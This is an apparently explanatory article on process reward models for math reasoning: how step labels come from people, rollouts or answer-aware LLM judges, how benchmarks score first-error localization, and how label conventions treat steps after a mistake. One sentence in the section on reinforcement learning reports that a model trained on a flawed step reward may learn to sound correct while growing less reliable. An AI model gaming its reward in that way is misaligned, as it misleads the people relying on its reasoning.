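# Process Reward Models Trained on Labels from a Judge That Knows Only the Final Answer

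## Background: rewarding answers, rewarding steps, and where step labels come from

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written solution. Developers build PRMs mainly to check the mathematical working that large language models write out before stating an answer. Training a PRM requires example solutions in which every step is labeled as correct or incorrect. People can supply these labels, but the work is slow and requires training in mathematics. A cheaper method is to have a strong language model, the teacher judge, label the steps after reading the solution alongside the known final answer. A smaller model, the student, then trains on those labels. The final answer is an imperfect guide to whether the steps are correct, because wrong steps sometimes lead to right answers.

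Take a bag of 64 marbles, 16 of them red. What is the chance of drawing a red one? Suppose a language model writes:

1. The chance is 16/64.
2. Note that 64 is a power of two.
3. Cancel the sixes in 16/64, which leaves 1/4.
4. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but step 3 is invalid because cancelling a shared digit is not a valid way to reduce a fraction. Cancelling the 2s in 12/24, for example, gives 1/4, but 12/24 equals 1/2. Step 2 is true, but no later step uses it. People miss this error too. In the foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), Doron Zeilberger retells a story of the writer Haim Shapira, who "simplified" 16/64 this way in front of a class of engineering students. None of them commented for more than a minute and a half.

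The whole solution is a trace, and each numbered line is a step. The reference answer is the answer the dataset gives as correct, here 1/4, without the reasoning behind it. The outcome of a trace is whether its final answer matches the reference answer. A trace like this one, with a correct outcome but a false or invalid step, is a correct-answer error trace.

### One score for the trace, or one for each step

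An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a single score to a whole trace, usually an estimate of the probability that the final answer is correct. Its training data are easy to produce. A developer samples many solutions, compares each final answer with the reference answer, and labels the solution 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The marble trace gets a 1. Many ORMs produce a number at every token (a word or piece of a word), but the training target at every token is the same outcome label, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The labels therefore don't mark errors in the reasoning.

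A PRM needs a label for each step. Write $x$ for the problem, $s_1, \ldots, s_K$ for the steps, $y_i$ for the label of step $i$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and $r_i$ for the model's estimate of the probability that step $i$ is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. The usual training objective is the cross-entropy between labels and estimates, which training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big( y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \big)$$

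Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given step. Step 3 of the marble trace should be labelled 0, so an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, while an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.1. If the labeller wrongly enters a 1, the two losses swap and training raises the score of digit-cancelling.

In practice, the model makes its estimate at the last token of each step, and the loss ignores all other tokens. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced the language model's word-predicting output layer with a small one that outputs a number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, kept the word-predicting layer and trained the model to predict a label as if it were the next word. The boundary between steps is also a convention. Zhang and colleagues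 split traces at blank lines, while Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line.

Step 4 of the marble trace raises an awkward question. It follows from step 3, it happens to be true, and it rests on an invalid move. Is it correct? Most researchers avoid having to decide. Lightman and colleagues labelled traces only up to the first incorrect step, and Zhang and colleagues deleted everything after it. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) goes further and defines the label of a whole trace as the position of its first error. With labels cut off in this way the two views coincide. If the first error is at step $j$, the loss above becomes

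$$-\log\big( r_1 r_2 \cdots r_{j-1}\,(1-r_j) \big),$$

which is the negative logarithm of the probability, by the model's own estimates, that steps 1 to $j-1$ are sound and step $j$ is not. A PRM that learns step labels is therefore learning first-error localization: naming the earliest wrong step, as opposed to noticing that something is wrong somewhere.

### What the scores are for

Reward models are most commonly used for best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. Since a PRM gives several scores per trace, the system needs a rule for combining them. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) took the minimum. If a PRM scored the marble steps 0.99, 0.9, 0.1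 and 0.9, the product would be 0.08 and the minimum 0.1, and under either rule the trace would score lower than a solution that divided the numerator and denominator by 16. A search can also use a PRM while solutions are still being written, dropping branches whose latest step scores badly.

Reinforcement learning is the other main use. The language model writes solutions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour whatever earned more. An ORM or an answer checker can give a reward only at the end of the trace, while a PRM can give one at every step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simply sets the reward for step $t$ to $\log r_t$. This is never positive, so a step can only lower the total or leave it unchanged, and a doubtful step lowers it a lot. The sum over the trace equals the logarithm of the product score that Lightman and colleagues used for ranking. Wang and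 colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 28.6% to 31.3% with ORM rewards at the end of each solution, and to 33.0% with PRM rewards after each step.

Rewarding individual steps also has drawbacks. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but hard to cheat when the answer checker is trustworthy, and process rewards as dense but dependent on a learned model that may be biased. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a PRM rewards plausible-looking steps, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs often beat ORMs at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. It suggests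 noisy step labels as one cause.

### A valid step and a promising prefix

"This step is valid" and "this solution will probably end in the right answer" sound like near neighbours, and much of the literature on PRMs slides from one to the other. A model that predicts the second is a value model. In reinforcement learning a value function is the reward that a system can expect from its present position onwards. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, that expectation is a probability:

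$$V(x, s_1, \ldots, s_i) = P(\text{final answer is correct} \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_i).$$

In the marble trace, value and validity differ at step 3. After that step the solution contains 1/4, and almost any continuation will report 1/4. The value of this prefix (the trace up to that point) is therefore close to 1, even though the validity of step 3 is 0.

A valid step can also have a low value. If a solution correctly begins with 12/24, a solver that always cancels shared digits will go on to write 1/4, so the step's value under that solver is 0. Unlike validity, value depends on which solver finishes the solution. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish between a PRM, which evaluates the current step, and a value model, which predicts what may come of it. Liu and colleagues likewise classify labelling methods by whether a step's label represents its correctness or its expected contribution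 to the final answer.

### Labels from people

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first full comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. It reports two error rates on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one incorrect step, as the marble trace does.

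The kind of supervision made little difference to final-answer error. A model that learned from final answers alone got 23.5% of problems wrong, and one that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their trace errors differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%, though these two figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The best systems, which used reward models, brought trace error below 4%. Uesato and colleagues cared about trace error for safety and teaching reasons. Bad reasoning is hard to catch when the answer is right, because filtering out wrong answers doesn't remove it.

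To train their PRM, they asked annotators to find the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if its content was incorrect, or if reaching the correct solution would require undoing it. The first condition concerns validity and the second concerns value. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, about a fifth of the data, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

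Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected roughly eighty times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Under these rules, "64 is a power of two" would be neutral at best. The resulting PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, and it beat both an ORM and majority voting (taking the most common final answer) however many candidates there were.

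The people who labelled PRM800K saw the correct final answer to each problem but no worked solution. Lightman and colleagues withheld worked solutions to avoid tying labellers to one path, and found that the answer sometimes helped labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. People were therefore marking steps with the answer in view before language models were used for the job. To get the most from each hour of labelling, the team mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, so the dataset can contain few solutions that reach the correct answer despite an error.

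Few groups could repeat this human labelling. Applicants had to pass a 30-question screening test, and fewer people are qualified to label harder mathematics. Wang and colleagues gave the cost of human annotation as their reason for seeking labels without it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes obtaining reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

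### Labels from machines

The method of Wang and colleagues produces what are now called Monte Carlo labels. It cuts a trace off after step $i$ and has a language model finish it N times. The soft label is the fraction of the N endings that match the reference answer, and the hard label is 1 if at least one ending matches and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues used eight endings per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions without an annotator. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so a Monte Carlo label estimates value. If all eight continuations of the marble trace after step 3 end in 1/4, that step, which cancels the sixes, gets a soft and a hard label of 1. Researchers disagree on what to call a model trained on such labels. Lambert counts it as a PRM as long as the loss works step by step, while Zhang and colleagues object that the recipe brings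 the principles of a value model into a PRM.

Judge labels come from a language model that reads the trace and gives a verdict on each step. In principle, this targets validity directly. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, mark the steps of 860,000 solutions. The approach has since spread beyond mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the reasoning model QwQ-32B to mark the steps of systems that search documents before they answer, and a human check of 50 traces confirmed 84% of the model's step labels. A judge is answer-aware if it sees the reference answer and answer-blind if it does not.

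Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. Lightman and colleagues already did this with reward models. Human labels were too expensive for all the experiments they wanted to run, so they used their large PRM to label data for models pretrained with about 200 times less compute. A student is useful because it takes less compute to run. A teacher judge may write paragraphs of analysis about every trace, while a student scores all the steps in one pass, and best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning may require scoring millions of traces.

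### Measuring error-finding: ProcessBench

Best-of-N accuracy is a poor test of whether a PRM can find errors, because the grader checks only the final answer. A PRM that selects the marble trace gets full credit. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench* to test error-finding directly. It contains 3,400 traces, 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH and two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each trace, a model must name the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. The correct answer for the marble trace is step 3. A PRM's answer is the first step it scores below a set threshold.

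Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics supplied the true labels. They also had the reference answers and solutions, because they hesitated over the harder problems without them. The benchmark included a trace only if three annotators out of at most five agreed on the location of the first error, which excluded about 30% of traces. The remaining labels are probably good, but the hardest cases are the most likely to be missing.

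The score is an F1, which here means the harmonic mean of two accuracies. Let $a$ be the share of erroneous traces in which the model names the correct step, and $b$ the share of correct traces that it passes as correct:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

A harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of its two inputs, so a model that passes everything, with $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, scores zero. A PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K reached $a = 53.1\%$ and $b = 95.3\%$ on the GSM8K part, which gives an F1 of 68.2, while the ordinary average would be 74.2. A model's overall score is the ordinary average of its F1 on the four parts.

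In *ProcessBench*, annotators found an error in 3.5% of the traces with a correct final answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Qwen and Llama models from 2024 wrote these traces, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the error rate rose with problem difficulty for every model in the set.

Even so, traces that reach the right answer despite an error are a minority of the benchmark's erroneous traces, 521 of 2,221 by the published counts. A model that located the first error in every wrong-answer trace and passed every right-answer trace would miss all 521, yet its average F1 would be 88.8, slightly above the 87.9 of o1-mini, the best model that Zheng and colleagues tested.

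## What the teacher judge is shown and how it produces labels

To get step labels from a judge, a developer needs problems with known answers, one or more models to write solutions, and a strong language model to mark them. The developer samples solution traces, splits them into steps, writes the judge's prompt, parses the verdicts, decides what to do with steps after the first error, and stores the steps they keep as training examples. We write $x$ for a problem, $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ for the steps of a trace, $a^*$ for the reference answer and $c_t$ for the judge's label on step $t$ (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). The student trains on $c_t$ as if it were the true label.

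### Sampling traces and splitting them

Zhang and colleagues started from about 500,000 problems with known answers and sampled six to eight solutions to each from Qwen math models with 7 and 72 billion parameters. Using several models gives a wider range of mistakes, and a student trained on one model's mistakes may miss another's. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) left out multiple-choice, true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions because a solver can guess the answers, which makes a right answer weak evidence of sound reasoning.

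Each trace then has to be split into steps. Each step gets one label, so a step with one true claim and one false claim is labeled 0, and the student gets no information about which claim was false. Splitting at blank lines is simple, but it can separate an equation from the sentence that introduces it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead had models write one paragraph at a time, with a single calculation or deduction in each. Their software joined any paragraph that held only an equation to the one before it.

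Eight models then tried to find the first error in their own wrong solutions. When the steps were numbered, the models pointed to the first error or an earlier step in 36–90% of cases, depending on the model. When they had to quote the faulty passage from the same text without numbers, the range was 17–67%. Pointing too early counts as a success, so a model that always picked step 1 would score 100%, though the larger models often picked the exact step. The true location of each error was estimated by consensus among three Claude models.

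Reasoning models complicate the splitting because they write long chains full of false starts. Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each chain as a short series of steps, keeping the calculations and case analyses and dropping the abandoned attempts. This gives the judge less to read, but the summary it marks can add or hide errors. A later check used the solvers' own summaries instead. Experts reviewed 50 solutions that the finished verifier had flagged and found that two were sound and the gaps had come from the summary.

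### What the judge knows besides the trace

The judge always sees the problem and at least part of the trace. The developer may also tell it whether the final answer is right, or give it the reference answer or a full reference solution. Each of these additions lets the judge infer something before it reads any reasoning.

| The judge also sees | What it can infer without reading the steps |
|---|---|
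| Nothing | How often solutions to such problems contain an error |
| One bit | If the answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong. If it is right, an error is less likely but possible |
| The reference answer $a^*$ | The same, plus how far off a wrong answer is |
| A reference solution | The same, plus intermediate results to compare with the steps |

When a trace's final answer is correct, the correctness bit and the reference answer carry the same information, because a judge that knows the answer is right can read $a^*$ off the last line. If the trace reaches that answer despite an error, as the marble one does, the reference answer shows the judge only that the final answer is right, which is evidence against the error that is actually there.

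When a trace's final answer is wrong, comparing it with $a^*$ can hint at the error. In an example from *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), four friends eat together, and two cook while the other two clean up. There are six ways to choose the cooks. A trace that ends in 12 is off by a factor of two, which suggests double counting.

Knowing only whether the final answer is correct is often enough to tell whether a trace contains an error. Half of the 3,400 traces in *ProcessBench* end in a wrong answer. A judge that reports an error in exactly those traces, without reading any steps, is right about whether an error exists in 2,879 traces, or 85%. It misses the errors in the other 521, which reach the correct answer despite a wrong step, and it can't locate any error. Inferring a wrong step from a wrong answer also assumes that the reference answer is right and that the problem has only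 one answer. Wu and colleagues warn the judge in their prompt that either assumption may be false.

Systems exist at both ends of the table. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses no answers. Its method places a "correct" or "incorrect" marker after each step and reads the probability that a language model assigns to the markers. This gives a plausibility score for every possible position of the first error, and reinforcement learning then trains a PRM to favour positions with high scores.

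*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) uses the reference answer but asks the judge for only one yes-or-no verdict on the whole chain of reasoning. The judge agreed with people on 97% of 200 solutions to GSM8K problems and caught all 91 that people had marked as flawed. In a second test on 200 reference solutions and their corrupted copies, the judge passed only five of the copies but rejected 41 of the originals. Such verdicts can filter traces, but they can't train a PRM directly because they don't locate the error.

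### A judge that knows only that the answer is wrong

Samanta and colleagues show the model the problem and the numbered reasoning chain. They tell it only that the final answer is incorrect and that at least one step therefore contains an error. The model must name exactly one step, the one where the reasoning first went wrong, rather than a later step where the effects of the error become visible. It must not re-solve the problem.

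For runs in which the model had judged the answer itself, the prompt instead describes the answer as "likely incorrect" and allows the model to reply 0, for no error. This change is sensible because requiring the model to name a wrong step forces a false label whenever that judgment is wrong.

One example asks for the distance between two parallel lines. In step 3, Qwen-32B used an unsuitable method, projecting onto an arbitrary perpendicular vector. Given a bit marking its answer as wrong, it picked step 4 as the error, rewrote the solution from there with the same faulty method, and got another wrong answer. On the next attempt it picked step 3, restarted from there, and reached the correct distance, 7. The bit was accurate both times but didn't indicate whether the error was in step 3 or step 4.

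### Why the judge still has to do the mathematics

The validity of step $t$ depends only on the problem and on steps $s_1$ to $s_t$. The reference answer $a^*$ can rule out some sets of labels. If a ten-step trace ends in a wrong answer, the labels can't all be 1, but the first error could be at any of the ten steps. To find it, the judge has to work out which steps follow from the problem and the earlier steps.

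A judge can catch some errors, such as $7 \times 8 = 54$, by checking a single step without understanding the problem. A missing case, a misread condition or a theorem that doesn't apply is harder to see. To catch these, the judge usually needs a correct derivation to compare with the trace, but the reference answer gives only the final result.

Suppose one trace solves the cooking problem by adding four friends and two jobs to get six. Another divides $4 \times 3$ by two, because the order of the two cooks doesn't matter. Both final answers match the reference, so a judge that can't count pairs has no basis for preferring the second trace.

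The reference answer still helps a judge that can almost solve the problem. If the judge's own derivation gives a different answer, it can recheck that derivation before labeling anyone else's steps. A judge that can't start the problem can use the reference answer only to check whether a solution's final answer is correct. Instructing the judge not to re-solve the problem may shorten its output, but checking a deduction takes much the same knowledge as making it. People have a similar difficulty, and even the *ProcessBench* annotators relied on reference solutions for the harder problems.

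### SPARE: matching steps to a reference solution

SPARE (Single-Pass Annotation with Reference-Guided Evaluation) also shows the judge the intermediate steps of a reference solution, taken from the worked solutions that come with datasets such as GSM8K and MATH. Its prompt presents the judge as a teacher grading homework, and numbers the sentences of the problem, the steps of the reference solution and the steps of the trace. For each step of the trace, the judge writes an explanation, lists the numbered items it relied on, names the type of any error, and then gives the label. It covers the whole trace in a single machine-readable output. The prompt includes five graded examples before the task.

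A step may merge several reference steps or complete only part of one, so the matching need not be one to one. About 20% of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed more than one reference step as a match. A step without a match can still pass if it follows from the problem or from other steps, a rule meant to protect valid alternative methods. But the prompt also includes an instruction to mark a step incorrect if it doesn't match the reference, so the judge may still reject steps from a valid but unusual method.

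Rizvi and colleagues compared SPARE with Monte Carlo labels, which are computed from repeated completions called rollouts. The SPARE judge was Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The last two rows of the table below cover steps that match a single reference step.

| | SPARE | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, MATH | 4,591 | 10,569 |
| Average time, MATH | 15.5 s | 40.5 s |
| Label accuracy, GSM8K | 87.5% | 87.3% |
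| Label accuracy, MATH | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Share of incorrect steps flagged | 70% | 85% |
| Share of flagged steps that are incorrect | 83% | 75% |

SPARE uses less than half as much compute as rollouts, and the two methods are almost equally accurate. SPARE misses twice as many wrong steps, while rollouts mark more correct steps as wrong. The hand-labelled test set had only 30 traces from GSM8K and 56 from MATH. Rizvi and colleagues used only clean reference solutions and left noisy ones to future work.

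The students are similarly lenient. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on 40,500 SPARE examples passed 89.2% of the correct traces in the MATH part of *ProcessBench* but located the first error in only 16.0% of the faulty ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 90.1% and 48.0% on the same two measures. The second model was larger and had about six times as many examples, so the labels don't account for the whole gap.

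### OPV: expert labels and an optional reference

Wu and colleagues argue that a model trained on a model judge's labels can't become much better than the judge, so they paid for human labels instead. In the name of their system, the Outcome-based Process Verifier (OPV), "outcome" means the summarised solution, not whether the answer is right. The verifier reads the summary and returns an explanation and the position of the first wrong step.

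The experts who labelled the training data had reference solutions. Three experts marked each summary. A label counted only if all three found no error, or if at least two placed an error within a two-step window. The experts accepted small flaws that two or three sentences could repair. To save effort, the team mostly sent them solutions on which the current verifier's verdict varied between runs. The project produced more than 40,000 labelled solutions.

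The labels then served as the target for reinforcement learning. If $\ell^*$ is the expert's position for the first error and $\hat\ell$ the verifier's, the reward is $-1$ when the verifier is wrong about whether an error exists. Otherwise it is

$$\lambda^{|\hat\ell - \ell^*|}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

which equals 1 for the exact step and shrinks with distance. A verifier can therefore earn something for a near miss on a hard trace.

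The reference solution is optional in the verification prompt, so the same model can work with or without one. The prompt describes it as a guide and allows other valid methods. Wu and colleagues ran OPV eight times on each of 674,000 math entries in a public training set whose compilers had checked only the final answers. At least six of the eight runs reported an error in 53,700 entries, and experts confirmed the errors in 88% of a sample of 50. This suggests that about 7% of the entries contain an error despite reaching the correct answer.

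### The whole trace, or only the steps so far

Whatever else the judge sees, it can read the trace whole or only up to the step in question. Write $J$ for the judge and $I$ for the added information:

$$c_t = J(x, s_1, \ldots, s_T, I) \quad \text{or} \quad c_t = J(x, s_1, \ldots, s_t, I).$$

Showing the judge the whole trace takes less compute than showing it one prefix at a time, because a single call labels every step. The prefix version needs a call for each step and rereads the early steps each time. For ten steps of equal length, the judge reads 55 step-lengths instead of 10, unless the software reuses earlier computation. With the whole trace, the judge also sees later steps that can reveal an earlier mistake, as when a probability comes out negative.

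The prefix version instead hides the end of the trace. The judge can't compare $a^*$ with the trace's final answer, so it can't pass or fail a step because of how the solution turns out. This protection is incomplete because an earlier step can reveal the outcome, as in the marble trace, where 1/4 already appears in step 3, the faulty step.

A student PRM scores each step from the prefix alone, so a judge that reads the whole trace bases its labels on information the student never has. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, tested a setup with this gap on household tasks in a text-based game. A small student model saw the actions up to step $t$ and rated the latest one positive, neutral or negative for progress. A larger teacher saw the full sequence and its outcome, and scored the student's rating from about $+0.8$ for a match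 with hindsight to about $-0.8$ for the opposite. The student's ratings improved, but they didn't reliably help to train an agent afterwards. The researchers attribute this to the fixed set of old trajectories, which no longer matched the agent's behaviour, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hindsight.

### A prompt for the marble trace

An answer-aware prompt for the marble trace could read as follows.

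> Below are a problem, its correct final answer and a solution in numbered steps. For each step, decide whether it is correct, whether the solution needs it, and whether it agrees with the steps before it. A correct final answer does not prove that the steps are correct. Explain your verdicts, then finish with one line per step giving the step number and three marks, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Problem: A bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red. What is the chance of drawing a red one? Correct final answer: 1/4. Solution: (1) The chance is 16/64. (2) Note that 64 is a power of two. (3) Cancel the sixes in 16/64, which leaves 1/4. (4) The answer is 1/4.

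Changing one line of what the judge is shown changes how much information it has. Without the line for the final answer, the judge is answer-blind. If the line reads "The final answer is correct", the judge gets one bit. If it reads "Divide 16 and 64 by 16, which gives 1/4", the judge gets a reference solution, but it can still mislabel a step. Step 3 has the same result as the reference, so a judge that compares results and ignores the operation will pass it.

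The first three steps should get 1, 1 and 0 for correctness, and step 2 should get 0 for necessity. A judge that grades the steps by the final answer will mark all four correct, because that answer matches.

A program then extracts the marks, and it needs a rule for replies that break the format. Samanta and colleagues take the last boxed number. If there is none, they look for the last mention of a numbered step, then for a final line with only a number, and otherwise record a failure. When they ask a model whether a solution is right and can't extract a verdict, they count the reply as "no". In a correction loop, that default can send a correct solution back for another attempt, which may replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a labelling pipeline, it would turn formatting mistakes into error labels, so discarding the trace is safer.

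Papers also number steps differently. OPV counts from 0 and uses $-1$ for "no error", while Samanta and colleagues count from 1 and use 0. Merging the two kinds of label without converting them would mislabel sound traces as having a wrong first step.

### Steps after the first error

The label for step 4 of the marble trace, which is true but rests on step 3, depends on the developer's rule.

| Step | Cut after the first error | Judge each step alone | Carry errors forward |
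|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | no label | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues cut the trace after the first error because they consider the validity of later steps irrelevant and fear that those steps would confuse the model. Wu and colleagues argue similarly that a later step may be valid in isolation but is mathematically unsound if its premises are false. Cutting is simple and avoids having to decide how to label the steps after the error, but it discards data. A ten-step trace with an error at step 3 yields three labels, only one of them negative.

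SPARE labels every step. One of its error types, "propagation", covers steps that carry over a mistake from an earlier step. A later step that doesn't depend on the mistake can still be marked correct. In the cooking example, the judge marked the first and third steps incorrect and the second correct. Labeling every step keeps more data, but the judge must work out which steps depend on which.

The rule is harder to apply when a reasoning model corrects its own mistake, which happens often. The OPV prompt instructs the judge to accept a step if a later one repairs it properly, so the label on step 3 can depend on step 7. That is reasonable for grading a finished solution, but a student that reads only the first three steps has no way to check whether a repair follows.

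### What goes into the training set

For an ordinary PRM, each stored example pairs an input, $(x, s_1, \ldots, s_t)$, with a target, $c_t$. The input leaves out the reference answer, the later steps and the judge's explanation. Rizvi and colleagues also sample equal numbers of positive and negative examples, because a student trained on unbalanced data can reach a low loss by favouring the more common label.

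*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) stores more: the question, the trace, whether its final answer is correct, and the position $z$ of the first wrong step. Its model predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the reasoning first goes wrong at step $t$, given that it was sound until then. The probability of a first error at $z$ and the probability of reaching the end without one are

$$p(z) = h(z)\prod_{t<z}\big(1-h(t)\big), \qquad S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big).$$

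If the final answer is wrong, training raises $p(z)$ and lowers $S(T)$. With $r_t = 1 - h(t)$, raising $p(z)$ amounts to minimising the ordinary PRM loss on a trace cut at its first error. If the final answer is right, training raises $S(T)$, which lowers $h(t)$ at every step. The marble trace has a right final answer, so even if a judge had correctly marked step 3 as the first error, the mark would not be used. Training would still lower the estimated risk of an error at the step that cancels the sixes.

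## The three checks: correctness, necessity and consistency

For each step $t$ in the marble trace, the judge is prompted to mark whether the step is correct ($c_t$), whether the solution needs it ($n_t$), and whether it agrees with the steps before it ($k_t$). Developers can define each mark in several ways, and the definition they choose determines how much the judge can learn from the final answer.

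### Correctness: true claims and valid inferences

A step may be correct because its claim is true, or because the claim follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Usually both hold, since a valid inference from true premises gives a true conclusion. In step 3 of the marble trace, however, it is true that 16/64 equals 1/4, but cancelling the sixes doesn't show it. A claim can also follow from earlier steps and be false if one of those steps is wrong. For example, if an earlier step wrongly gives the chance of red as 1/3, it follows that the chance of another colour is 2/3, which is false.

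The reference answer $a^*$ can help a judge check whether a claim is true. A judge that knows the chance is 1/4 can reject "red is more likely than not" and accept "red is less likely than not" without reading the reasoning. This works only for claims that bear on the answer, and it doesn't show whether the trace justifies them. Every numerical claim in the marble trace is true, so a judge that uses the answer to look for false claims will find none.

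A step can fail the correctness check for several reasons, and Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, built a benchmark that separates them. They had GPT-4o add particular kinds of flaw to fully correct solutions from PRM800K, which gave 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. One kind of flaw contradicts an established fact. Another applies a rule that holds elsewhere but not here. Step 3 fits this description well, because cancelling works for shared factors but not for shared digits. A third kind leaves out a condition that the argument needs.

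The benchmark's score combines performance on sound and flawed steps, and random guessing gets 50. Fourteen open PRMs averaged 61.5 on contradicted facts, 56.3 on misapplied rules and 54.4 on missing conditions, while people scored between 81 and 85 on all three. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap with people has probably narrowed. It makes sense, though, that the PRMs scored lowest on missing conditions, since an omission is harder to see than a mistake within a step.

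### Errors that spread, stop or lead nowhere

Long traces from reasoning models often contain a mistake and its repair. Suppose the marble problem had produced this trace instead:

1. The chance is 16/64.
2. 64 divided by 16 is 3, so the chance is 1/3.
3. The chance of another colour is therefore 2/3.
4. Wait, 16 × 3 is only 48. 64 divided by 16 is 4, so the chance is 1/4.
5. The answer is 1/4.

Cutting the trace after the first error would discard steps 3 to 5, including the repair. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) objects that a PRM trained this way never learns what a recovery looks like, and proposes two rules for the steps after a mistake. Under "error propagation", a step is incorrect if it builds on the mistake without correcting it or trying something new. Under "error cessation", a step is correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. Step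 3 is therefore incorrect, and steps 4 and 5 are correct.

To see whether existing PRMs had trouble with such traces, Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the model later repaired. They measured how often each PRM judged the solutions correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the PRMs from Zhang and colleagues, fell from 98% on the clean set to 88% on the repaired one. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and the *Math-Shepherd* model from 79% to 27%. These drops are hard to interpret because a PRM that gives step 2 above a low score has found a real error, yet may score worse on this measure as a result.

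The team then put the two rules into a judge's prompt, collected 1.7 million training samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM. They tested it on the individual steps of 800 solutions, with labels from OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators. The new PRM passed 81% of the correct steps, and 85% of the steps it passed were correct. The figures for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were 97% and 63%, so it let many more wrong steps through. The test labels probably followed the same two rules, which would have favoured the new PRM because its training used those rules.

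The rules also don't cover a step that neither builds on an earlier mistake nor corrects it, such as a line after step 2 that reads "48 of the marbles are not red". SPARE's convention would pass that line because it doesn't depend on anything false.

In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in reasoning about sound recordings. Their benchmark has 3,872 traces with 23,497 labelled steps, about 41% of them erroneous. They call a step locally valid if it follows from its immediate context and adds no new error. A step that comes after a mistake still passes if it only restates or organises earlier steps. It fails if it relies on the mistake to reach a further conclusion, such as ruling out an answer option, and it is then given the same error type as the original mistake. For example, if one step includes a dog bark that isn't in the recording and a later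 step picks an answer because of the bark, both count as errors about which sounds exist.

Their prompt for the annotating models adds a stricter condition. A false claim counts as an error only if the steps leading to the answer rely on it, or if it appears in the answer itself. Wrong ideas in abandoned exploratory branches therefore don't count, since they don't affect the final argument.

The repaired trace gets different labels under each convention:

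| Step | Cut after the first error | Each step alone | Propagation and cessation | Only errors the answer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | no label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | no label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | no label | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The final answer is 1/4 in every column, so it can't help in choosing between them. The last column is defensible for grading a finished solution, but it would be harmful as training data for a PRM, as with OPV's rule for repaired steps, because the student would learn that 64 divided by 16 is 3. The same false step would get a 0 in a trace that never recovered, so the label partly depends on how the trace turned out, even if the judge never sees the reference answer. Zhao and colleagues built a test set rather than a training set, but a developer who used their rule to label training data would have this problem.

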